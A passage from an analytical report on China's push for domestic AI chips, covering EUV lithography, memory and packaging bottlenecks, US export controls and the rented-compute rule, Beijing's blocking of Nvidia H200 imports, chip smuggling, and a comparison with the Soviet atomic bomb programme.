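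The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. ASML built its first working prototype in 2001, and commercial chips followed in 2019. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer at the research firm SemiAnalysis, thought the Chinese could do it faster, since "commercial EUV now exists, so they aren't starting from zero".

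Most of this comes from two people whom Reuters did not name, and only the general effort has received some confirmation since. In October 2026 Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, said that China was developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

Progress in 2026 was modest. According to Tom's Hardware, the Shenzhen machine had still not exposed a wafer by August. A weaker light source takes longer to print each wafer. ASML's production machines use about 600 watts of EUV light, and a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology had reached about 100. In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a separate 15-watt source. The company says 90 percent of the source's components are Chinese, but Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts mass production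 three to five years away.

The experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a commercially viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that Beijing publicises prototypes partly to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. He recalls that China announced a less advanced lithography machine a few years ago, and he has not heard of anyone using it in mass production. These doubts are compatible with the insiders' date of 2030, because making a few working chips on a prototype is much easier than running a machine all day at a reasonable cost. But the 2028 target looks very optimistic, since the machine had not yet exposed a wafer in 2026.

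Reuters' sources called the project China's version of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The way it is organised fits the comparison. The state runs the project and has classified it under national security. Recruits work under false names, with matching identity cards, and Huawei keeps its teams apart so that they do not know what the others are doing. Some Huawei employees sleep at work during the week. Huawei's chief executive, Ren Zhengfei, briefs senior leaders, and Ding Xuexiang, a confidant of Xi Jinping, oversees the wider chip strategy.

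The Manhattan Project label fits the work less well. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 3,000 researchers work across the programme, whereas the Manhattan Project employed over 100,000 people. The Americans were also building something new, while the Shenzhen team is copying a working machine with help from people who have inside knowledge of it. That is closer to what Kurchatov's team did with the American plutonium bomb.

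### Fabrication

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes the processors for Huawei's AI chips. Its best process in mass production, called N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The process that Taiwan's TSMC will use for Nvidia's next generation of chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030, because SMIC has to work without EUV lithography. SMIC still makes its advanced chips on ASML's immersion machines, which need spare parts and servicing.

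Another problem is defects, which are scattered over a wafer, so a large chip is more likely to contain one than a small chip. Huawei's previous AI chip, the Ascend 910C, had two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, and TSMC reportedly made many of these pieces before Washington stopped the supply. For the 950, Huawei reduced each piece to about 400 square millimetres, probably so that SMIC could produce enough working ones.

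SMIC was running at 98 percent of capacity in November 2026, and buyers such as the AI company DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest domestic chips, according to Benjamin Ho, a strategist at Maybank Investment Banking Group (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back*). But SMIC makes many other kinds of chip too, so China's AI chip shortage is not necessarily a shortage of factories. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month on its advanced lines by the end of 2026, and that Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000 of them. If that is roughly right, Beijing could make room for more AI chips by displacing other customers, but it would still need memory for those chips.

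### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. The world's main suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The Chinese suppliers are CXMT and the much smaller XMC, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM is two generations behind the best.

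Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American restrictions on it took effect. Huawei used much of this supply in 2025, and Epoch AI expects the rest to run out in 2026. CXMT was devoting only about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, though SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

The shortage has shaped the Ascend 950. Huawei makes one version, the 950PR, with slower memory that CXMT can supply in quantity. This version is designed for the stage when a model processes a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but less data movement. Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the other version, the 950DT.

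Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as China's two suppliers can provide to Huawei, and that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028 as the Chinese plants expand. But by then Nvidia's chips will do about nine times as much computing per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, up from nearly three times in 2026. So if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028, even with CXMT making far more memory.

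These forecasts depend on uncertain figures for wafers, defects and smuggling. Smuggling is the hardest to estimate, but it may not change the comparison with Nvidia much. Epoch AI calculated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028 (at a cost of over $40 billion), it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

### Packaging and software

Packaging is the step that joins processors and memory into one finished device. China is relatively strong in packaging because foreign companies have outsourced it for decades to firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian. AI chips need a more difficult kind, in which thousands of tiny wires connect the processor to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The product to match is TSMC's CoWoS, and TSMC plans to more than double its maximum package size between 2026 and 2028.

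Since SMIC cannot shrink its transistors much further, Huawei plans to stack processors on top of one another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. China can still import most of the machines for joining two layers. Huawei is starting with phone chips in 2026 and expects to use the technique in an AI chip in 2030. Defects are again the reason for the delay. In an example from Epoch AI, 70 percent of a factory's small phone chips work, but at the same rate of defects only 12 percent of the largest AI chips would. Since a stack needs two working chips, about half of the phone stacks would work, but only about 1 percent of the AI stacks.

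Software may be the easiest gap to close over time, because no supplier can withhold it in the way ASML withholds a machine. Developers program Nvidia chips with a set of tools called CUDA. Huawei released its equivalent, CANN, in 2018, but it is still far less mature. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek's researchers found that the Ascend 910C performs 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The chip shortage gives Chinese developers a strong reason to work on CANN's faults, and Huawei has open-sourced many of its components so that they can.

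### How much China still gets from abroad

China's AI chip industry looks strongest when measured by sales within the country. Sigrid Wang, lead technology analyst at the advisory firm Hutong Research, estimates that Nvidia had 55 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, while Bernstein put its share at 66 percent in 2024. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecast that domestic chips would take nearly 90 percent of the high-end market in 2026.

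That would be a remarkable change in one year, but domestic share is a poor measure of self-reliance because it rises when Nvidia's chips stop arriving, even if Chinese factories make no more chips. In December 2025 TrendForce expected domestic suppliers to take only about half of the 2026 market, and by August it thought new Nvidia shipments into China were highly uncertain. Huawei did nearly double its production in 2026, but long waits for chips suggest buyers wanted many more.

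Sales figures for China also leave out the foreign computing power that Chinese companies get in other ways. Wang estimates that overseas data centres supply roughly 30 percent of the AI compute available to Chinese firms. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the share at about 24 percent and estimates that smuggled American chips supply another 22 percent. *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존* (정, 2026), a Korean news report on these estimates, adds that the AI company Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses access to compute abroad.

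Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all the AI compute China had.

### Domestic output and rented compute: a worked example

To compare the chips China makes with those it rents, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, which can be added up across different chips. They divide the number of operations a chip can do in a second by the number an H100 can do. An Ascend 950 does about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and an H100 does 1,979 trillion, so the Ascend counts as 0.505 of an H100. The older Ascend 910C has no 8-bit mode, so analysts compare it at 16 bits. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, rate it at 0.76 of an H100.

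Epoch AI's middle estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026:

| Chip | Chips made in 2026 | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.76 | 327,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 0.505 | 162,000 |
| **All** | **1,500,000** | | **868,000** |

Epoch AI's own total is 880,000, which differs slightly because Epoch rates the 910C slightly higher. Epoch assumes that Huawei makes about 80 percent of China's domestic AI compute, so all Chinese chipmakers together would produce about **1.1 million** H100-equivalents in 2026 (880,000 ÷ 0.8).

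Before Washington restricted overseas rentals in November, the Institute for Progress projected that Chinese firms would have access to about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad at the end of 2026. China's entire chip industry therefore produces only slightly more computing power in a year than Chinese firms were projected to rent.

The comparison rests on several assumptions, and most of them flatter the domestic chips:

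- The 1.1 million is a year's production, and the 1 million is what is available for rent at one moment. China also has domestic chips from earlier years, so these figures do not give shares of its total compute.
- Chips take time to install. With the four-month delay that Cottier and Bye assume, and steady production, about a third of the chips made in 2026 would not yet be running at the end of the year.
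- H100-equivalents count only peak arithmetic. Nvidia's better software gets more useful work out of the same number on paper, and half of Huawei's chips are 950PRs, which are a poor substitute for rented Nvidia chips in training.
- The domestic total includes foreign parts. Without the 910Cs and the 80,000 950DTs that Epoch AI assigns to smuggled memory, Huawei's output falls to about 500,000 H100-equivalents. This assumes that the memory in the 950PR is Chinese, which is likely but unconfirmed. The chips with Chinese-made HBM come to only about 120,000.

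If Chinese companies lost all their rented compute, they could in principle replace it with about a year of domestic production, but that would leave no new chips for anything else. They were also planning to rent much more. The Institute for Progress had projected that they would be using 2.8 million H100-equivalents abroad by the end of 2027, up 1.8 million in a year. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would be making about 1 million a year by 2028.

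## How has Beijing answered US export controls?

Beijing has paid for Chinese substitutes, pressed companies not to buy American chips, retaliated against American firms, and tolerated or helped efforts to evade the controls. It has also turned down most of what Washington was willing to sell. In December 2025 the Trump administration approved exports of Nvidia's H200, which was more useful for training AI models than any chip Chinese companies could make. Eleven months later, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them into the mainland.

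### The controls, from Huawei to the H20

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the controls. In May 2019 it put Huawei on its Entity List, so American companies needed a licence to supply Huawei. TSMC in Taiwan could still make Huawei's chips until 2020, when BIS claimed authority over chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools. TSMC stopped deliveries that September. Huawei stockpiled as many chips as it could and later took its designs to SMIC.

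The October 2022 rule covered all of China. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded thresholds for both computing performance and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Washington would refuse these licences by default, according to ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). The rule also restricted the tools for making advanced chips and barred Americans from helping Chinese plants make them.

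Nvidia responded with two chips for China, the A800 and H800, which had slower connections to other chips but about the same computing power as its best products. In October 2023 BIS replaced the test for connection speed with limits on total computing power and computing power per square millimetre, which covered both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had low computing power but a lot of fast memory, so it was well suited to running trained models. In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking tool, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List.

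The Biden administration's last major step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that BIS presented partly as an answer to "serious circumvention". The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

In April 2025 the US government stopped sales of the H20 chip to China by requiring a licence. It reversed the decision in July. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes the reversal as an attempt to return to the situation before October 2022 and keep China dependent on American technology. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had said much the same on television, adding that the H20 was not even America's third-best chip.

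After Washington lifted its ban on the H20, which had lasted about three months, Chinese officials made use of Lutnick's remarks and imposed something close to a ban of their own. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia Thrown Out of China* (2025) recounts that they called the H20 a "security risk" and steered companies towards Chinese chips, and that Nvidia had stopped producing the H20 by late August.

### The rule on rented compute

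Until November 2026 the controls applied to chips and tools that crossed a border, so a Chinese company could still rent time on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, for example. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote an interim rule to close this gap, and BIS (2026) announced it. The rule became public on 16 November and took effect three days later.

The rule controls chip exports rather than rental contracts. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, or with a Chinese parent. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores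 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, at one site or across several linked ones. Chinese firms had been expected to rent far more than that abroad, about a million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. BIS also required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. It formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule as well.

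According to the ChinaTechNews article, a data centre operator may escape the rule by hiding its customers, because the rule depends on what the exporter knows about them. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department license the renting itself. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not done so by the start of December.

### Money and orders for Chinese chips

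Customer orders may matter as much to a Chinese chipmaker as money from the state's investment fund. A new chip or machine improves when customers use it every day and report its faults, but few will choose it if they can buy something better from Nvidia.

Beijing has responded to US export controls partly by creating customers for Chinese chips and chipmaking equipment. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had banned foreign AI chips from new data centres built with state money, and had ordered the removal of those already installed in some unfinished ones. In December Reuters reported that chipmakers adding capacity had to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers. State companies also help test Chinese technology. In June 2026 China Mobile's Hubei branch and Huawei used a live telecoms network to test a system that runs AI models on Huawei's Ascend chips,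 according to *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times.

The pressure on private companies is less formal. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, which Nvidia denied building. The suspicion was convenient for Beijing but not absurd, since members of Congress had proposed that American AI chips be able to report their location. In September the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to cancel orders for another Nvidia product made for China. Jimmy Goodrich of RAND, quoted by 24/7 Wall St., said that Beijing's desires for the best chips and for domestic ones "are in conflict with one another".

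### Rare earths and investigations

Beijing usually retaliates soon after an American measure, and with something that American companies will notice:

- In May 2023, seven months after the first national chip controls, it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips from the American company Micron.
- In August 2023 it began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, it banned their sale to the United States altogether.
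- Six days after that ban, its market regulator opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia over an acquisition that the company had completed in 2020. The regulator announced a preliminary finding against Nvidia in September 2025.
- In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and lasers. They covered foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese material, and uses in advanced chips would get case-by-case review.

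Beijing's most powerful response by far was the rare-earth export rule it announced in October 2025, because China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths. Ten days earlier, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had extended its blacklists to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted firm. Trump and Xi met at the end of October, and each side suspended its new rule for a year.

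Rare earths had also helped Beijing earlier in 2025. In April it began requiring export licenses for seven of them in response to American tariffs, and Lutnick later said that the resumption of H20 sales to China was part of the negotiations over rare earths. The H20 may not have been what Beijing wanted most, which could explain why it would use its best leverage to win back the chip and then tell companies not to buy it. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials were asking Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needs to make its own chips.

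As of early December, Beijing had responded mildly to the November 2026 rule. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry objected the day after the rule, saying it interfered with normal trade and disrupted supply chains. China also warned of countermeasures, but Trump and Xi still held their summit a few days later.

### Stockpiling, renting and smuggling

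Chinese companies have repeatedly bought ahead of expected rules, as they did with foreign high-bandwidth memory. There are signs that they did the same with computing power in 2026. Tencent's free cash flow in the third quarter was negative 69.1 billion yuan, but it would have been positive 16.9 billion without prepayments of some 86 billion yuan ($12 billion). The blog post *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026) links Tencent's move into net debt to purchases of compute.

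Renting American chips abroad was legal, or at least Chinese companies and the data centre operators they rented from treated it as legal. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's current claims about earlier deals "contestable". *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes suspicions that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips. The Justice Department is also investigating whether chips that Megaspeed bought ended up in China.

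Smuggling is illegal under American law, and there is some evidence that the Chinese state takes part. *The New York Times* reported in November 2026 that the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence service, had been helping companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips for at least two years, through a unit that answers directly to the minister. EconoTimes' *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips* (2026) reports that sellers in Shenzhen openly advertise restricted Nvidia servers and that Chinese universities have bought them through official procurement. It also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that smugglers will have brought in about 1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

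Lax policing could explain open advertising, but not a dedicated unit in the intelligence service. If the *Times* report is right, Beijing was using its spies to get American chips in the same months that its planners were blocking legal ones.

### The chips Beijing would not let in

In December 2025, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's best chips but far better than the H20. By May 2026, Washington had licensed about ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

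For months, Nvidia shipped hardly any H200 chips to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a congressional committee in July that the number shipped was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The obstacle was on the Chinese side, where every purchase needed separate approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, which was not granting it.

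In July *The Information*, a technology publication, reported that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission for limited numbers of Nvidia's H200 chips. Hsiao (2026) called the plan "tentative" in *What China's rumored limited reopening to Nvidia's H200 implies*. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 of the chips. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* cites a *Financial Times* report that regulators wanted companies to keep most of the chips the US allows them to buy in Hong Kong, though Hong Kong does not have the electricity to run that many.

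By early November two people familiar with the matter were putting the Hong Kong stockpile at about 600,000 chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. The published figures come from different sources and do not add up neatly, but they show where the sales stopped:

| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Advanced chips that Washington approved for Chinese buyers | nearly 900,000 |
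| H200s held in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| H200s allowed under Beijing's July plan | fewer than 200,000 |
| H200s received by each of several large companies | about 10,000 |

An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100 and has more memory, so the stockpile equals about 600,000 H100-equivalents, or more than half of what all Chinese chipmakers together will produce in 2026. Beijing gave this up in a year when Chinese companies were badly short of compute. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about triple the price a year earlier, even though Washington had legalised the chip in the meantime.

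The H200 offer is the closest thing in recent history to a test of whether China will accept a substitute for making its own chips. China appears to have refused, but the terms were poor enough that a government that only wanted a dependable supply of chips, from anyone, might have refused too. The H200s were an older model, only approved companies could buy them, and the US Treasury took a quarter of the revenue. Washington could also cancel the licences at any time, and it had already banned the H20 and allowed it again in a single year.

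Events then justified Beijing's caution. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips. In the previous quarter it had sent $2.4 billion worth of them and related products to China, though some may have gone only as far as Hong Kong. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research institute, told the *Global Times*, speaking of the export controls, that the United States "eases them for a while, then revokes the licenses".

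Beijing's refusal was also selective. Under the July plan, companies could use H200s to train models, but officials wanted them to give priority to Chinese processors for inference, or running a finished model. Chinese chips are weakest at training but handle many inference jobs adequately. Like many governments protecting a young industry, Beijing was willing to admit foreign chips where it had no good substitute, and it steered other orders to its own chipmakers.

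Jeff Smith, director of the Heritage Foundation's Asian Studies Center, argues that Beijing eventually wants Nvidia out of China but cannot yet do without it. He made the case in *The National Interest*. RealClearPolitics linked to it on 24 November in *China Wants Nvidia Out, Just Not Yet* (2026), and Heritage published it in December. According to EconoTimes's summary, Huawei wants American chips blocked so that Chinese companies must buy its own, while Tencent, ByteDance, Moonshot and DeepSeek urgently need Nvidia's. Beijing therefore reserves most of the home market for Huawei and lets the AI companies get American compute through small approved imports, foreign data centres and smuggling.

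Smith's account explains why Beijing would hold back legal chips but tolerate smuggled ones, which the refusal alone does not explain. Chips bought on the black market at three times the price are no great threat to Huawei's sales, but 600,000 legal ones would be. Beijing's policy may be less planned than Smith suggests, though. It has blocked and allowed Nvidia imports several times since mid-2025, and much the same would happen if two factions were taking turns winning the argument.

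Either way, what Beijing turned down was dependence on a supplier that Washington controls. It was still very keen to have the computing power.

### Did the controls create the drive?

US export controls did not create China's drive for chip self-reliance. The Chinese state had chip programmes by 2006, an investment fund by 2014 and targets for domestic components by 2015. Huawei announced its Ascend AI chips in October 2018, seven months before Washington put it on the Entity List. It is harder to establish how much the controls added to the drive.

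Rhodium Group writes that the 2022 export controls "turbocharged" China's drive for chip self-reliance. A commentary in Fortune (2025) argues that the controls made chips a matter of national pride and set off a wave of investment, and that American companies may never regain the Chinese market. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) likewise predicts that cutting off American chips will push China to get better at making its own.

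The state investment fund's figures do not suggest that Beijing completely changed its priorities in October 2022. The fund's three rounds grew steeply between 2014 and 2024, but China's economy roughly doubled over the same decade. The rounds equaled about 0.22 percent of GDP in 2014, 0.21 percent in 2019 and 0.26 percent in 2024. The 2024 round was still the largest, both in absolute terms and as a share of GDP, and the fund is only one part of state support.

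There is much better evidence that the controls changed what companies would buy. Until 2020 Huawei, the best chip designer in China, had TSMC make its most advanced chips. SMIC could not compete with TSMC for that work, so it had less reason and less opportunity to improve. The American rule of 2020 gave SMIC the most demanding customer in the country, which no Chinese subsidy had done. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC.

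Similarly, Chinese toolmakers' share of chipmaking equipment orders in China more than tripled between 2022 and 2025. American, Dutch and Japanese restrictions arrived at the start of that period, giving Chinese plants that had ignored domestic machines for years a reason to try them. Beijing's purchasing rules may explain part of the rise, but they would have been hard to impose on chipmakers that could still buy whatever they wanted from abroad.

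Demand for AI chips themselves is harder to interpret. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 rule, so Chinese companies would have wanted many more chips of every kind in the following years whatever Washington did. They also still want American chips. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that complies with the controls, worth more than $35 billion at list price. The two governments have therefore forced much of these companies' move to Chinese chips.

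When Washington allowed H20 sales again and approved the H200, Beijing tightened its own restrictions on American chips. If US controls had been driving Beijing's push for self-reliance from day to day, loosening them should have weakened it. Perhaps the effort never depended much on the controls, or perhaps they had permanently convinced Beijing that American supply was unreliable. Either way, selling China chips now is unlikely to end the effort. Just Security, writing from the American side, also calls it an "illusion" that selling chips can trap China inside the American ecosystem.

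### Do the controls slow China more than they spur it?

Supporters of the controls mostly accept that China wants to make its own chips, but they judge the policy by how much computing power China has in the meantime. In *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake*, Smith and Burack (2025) argue that the controls were meant to prolong an American lead during a critical period, not to work perfectly or forever. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* calls the chip shortage the most significant threat to China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

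Their best evidence came from Chinese executives in the week after the November rule. On 18 November Tencent's president, Martin Lau (Liu Chiping), told investors that the company's next Hunyuan model might take longer to develop. "It sets everyone back in China," he said, as quoted by Kok and colleagues. The next day Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for building data centres. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre meant to serve ByteDance, and at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to South-East Asia.

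Executives may have their own reasons for blaming Washington, and Tencent had just reported revenue below market expectations and a 6 percent fall in operating profit. But a company gains little by telling shareholders that its next product will be late, and Lau was specific about the damage. According to 卫夕指北, Tencent expected the rule to affect training, while inference and cloud revenue were unaffected for now. Tencent was also withdrawing from some of the computing contracts it had paid for in advance.

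Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute describes the same division, notably in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper. Chen thinks the H20s and H200s already in China can sustain current services for another six to twelve months. Training the next generation of flagship models is harder, because thousands of chips have to work together reliably for months and changing suppliers means rewriting software.

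Start-ups may suffer most. Benjamin Ho of Maybank told Kok and colleagues that Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu had invested early in domestic data centres, while Moonshot and MiniMax would have to rent capacity from these rivals.

The argument that the controls backfire concerns their longer-term effects. Castro (2026), in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, argues that sweeping new restrictions would weaken American chip companies and help their Chinese competitors, and prefers targeted enforcement. Chen expects Chinese chips to win the inference market first, because inference services already have users. Once developers have made their models run reliably on other hardware, Nvidia loses its CUDA software advantage. vLLM Ascend, an open-source project for running models on Huawei's chips, already lists support for DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

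Supporters of the controls mostly focus on how good Chinese AI models will be in the next two or three years, while critics mostly focus on how good Chinese chips will be in five or ten. The controls can easily hold back the models while helping the chips improve. Whether that tradeoff is worth it for Washington depends on how much the next few years of AI matter compared with the following decade, which can't be determined from chip statistics.

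The controls have left Chinese companies with less computing power than they would otherwise have, but they have also made China more determined, with both the companies and the state more willing to put up with inferior Chinese products. Lau expected both effects. Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026) reports his view that the American embargo will slow AI down but that the domestic supply chain will catch up. TMTPost, a Chinese technology news site, adds that he expected Chinese suppliers to move into inference first, and faster than before.

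## Where does the comparison with the Soviet bomb hold, and where does it fail?

The comparison holds fairly well for chips and poorly for Chinese companies' work on AI models. Beijing's effort to replace foreign lithography machines and memory chips resembles Stalin's programme in its motives and partly in its methods. China's own atomic bomb programme, which Beijing started with foreign help and finished without it, is a better match for the chip effort.

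| | Soviet bomb, 1945–49 | Chinese AI and chips, since 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| What set it off | Hiroshima | No single event for the AI plan; US export controls intensified an older chip effort |
| Who directs it | Beria's Special Committee | A Communist Party commission for chips; mostly companies for AI models |
| Who pays | The state | The state and companies for chips; mostly companies and investors for models |
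| Secrecy | Nearly total | Public plans and products; a secret EUV project |
| Bottleneck | Uranium and plutonium | Advanced lithography and high-bandwidth memory |
| Use of the rival's goods | Stolen designs, but no American supplies | Bought, rented and smuggled American chips |
| Finish line | A test explosion | None for AI; an all-Chinese supply chain for chips |

### What the two drives share

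Like Stalin, who refused to accept an American monopoly on the bomb, Xi Jinping does not want his country to depend on the United States, in his case for the technology its industry needs. The Hoover Institution (2023) describes a "never again" mentality that has grown under Xi. Some in China compare export controls to the "century of humiliation", when foreign powers dominated the country, and speak of rivals trying to "strangle" it. One person with knowledge of the EUV project told Reuters that Beijing wants the United States "100% kicked out of its supply chains". The worry predates the controls, as DigiChina's *Chips for China I* finds that official statements already tied semiconductors to national security in 2013 and 2014.

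This is the best evidence that talks meant to persuade China to give up making its own chips would very probably fail. If Beijing fears that an American supplier will cut it off, an offer of more American chips does not address that fear.

Both governments also put the goal ahead of its cost. Stalin told Kurchatov not to look for cheap methods. Xi has called for "shock brigades and special forces to storm the passes" in technology, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Xi's strategy in the US-China chip war*. In the Global Times (2022), independent analyst Fu Liang made the economic case for this approach, arguing that small Chinese firms lack the money, research skills and ability to bear risk that lithography demands, so the government has to mobilise the whole industry.

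Beijing has not had to sacrifice nearly as much for AI and chips as Stalin did for the bomb, because China is rich, whereas Stalin diverted electricity and engineers from a country in ruins. Gallagher (2019), in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, points out that Chinese leaders kept military spending at about 2 percent of GDP for three decades when they could have afforded more. They seem to weigh strategic goals against economic ones more evenly than Stalin did. Beijing is clearly willing to spend money on chips, but nobody knows how much hardship it would accept for them.

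Both countries learned from the leader's work, by legal and illegal means. The Soviet Union had the spy Klaus Fuchs and an official American history of the bomb project, and China has former ASML engineers and second-hand machines. In 2019, ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. He filed for bankruptcy and, according to court documents cited by Reuters, continues to operate in Beijing with government support. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz summarises, concludes from Soviet spying that even security as tight as Los Alamos's would not stop rival AI teams from staying close behind. If Ord is right, this weakens the usual alternative to talks, which is to keep the technology away from the rival.

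The last similarity is suspicion of the leading country's offers. Moscow saw the Baruch Plan as a way to keep the Soviet Union behind. According to one work in Hatz's review, rivals can be expected to see AI proposals that lock in one country's lead the same way. The US commerce secretary's remarks about the H20 chip gave Beijing some grounds for suspicion.

Suspicion of this kind would lead Beijing to reject a cap on computing power that left American companies permanently ahead. It is much less of an obstacle to exchanging warnings about accidents, which would not lock in either side's position. Suspicion therefore affects which terms Beijing would accept, but it does not show that every offer would be futile.

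### What differs

The two programmes had different triggers. Stalin's crash programme to build the bomb began two weeks after Hiroshima. No comparable shock preceded China's 2017 AI plan. The closest event came in May 2017, two months before the plan was published, when a program made by the British AI company DeepMind beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player of the board game Go. The win was a striking demonstration, but it did not threaten anyone, and the State Council gave slow growth and an ageing population as reasons for its plan.

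A government that starts a program out of economic hope probably has less reason to refuse an agreement than one that starts out of fear, but it may also have less reason to want one. Hiroshima made governments take international control of atomic energy seriously, while AI has produced no comparable consensus about its danger, according to several of the works Hatz reviews. The absence of such an event for AI therefore weakens the prediction that Beijing will behave like Stalin, but it does not make an agreement much more likely.

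Unlike a bomb program, AI development produces working models at every stage. If the Soviet Union had agreed to stop in 1948, it would have had a half-built industry and no weapon. China would still have useful models whenever an agreement to slow down took effect, so limits are easier for it to accept than they were for Stalin.

The lack of a final test in AI also creates a problem for negotiators. The test of August 1949 made the Soviet Union a nuclear power like the United States, and later arms control started from that fact. No single AI model will prove to Beijing that it has caught up. If China's leaders want to feel equal before they accept limits, it could be a very long time before they accept any.

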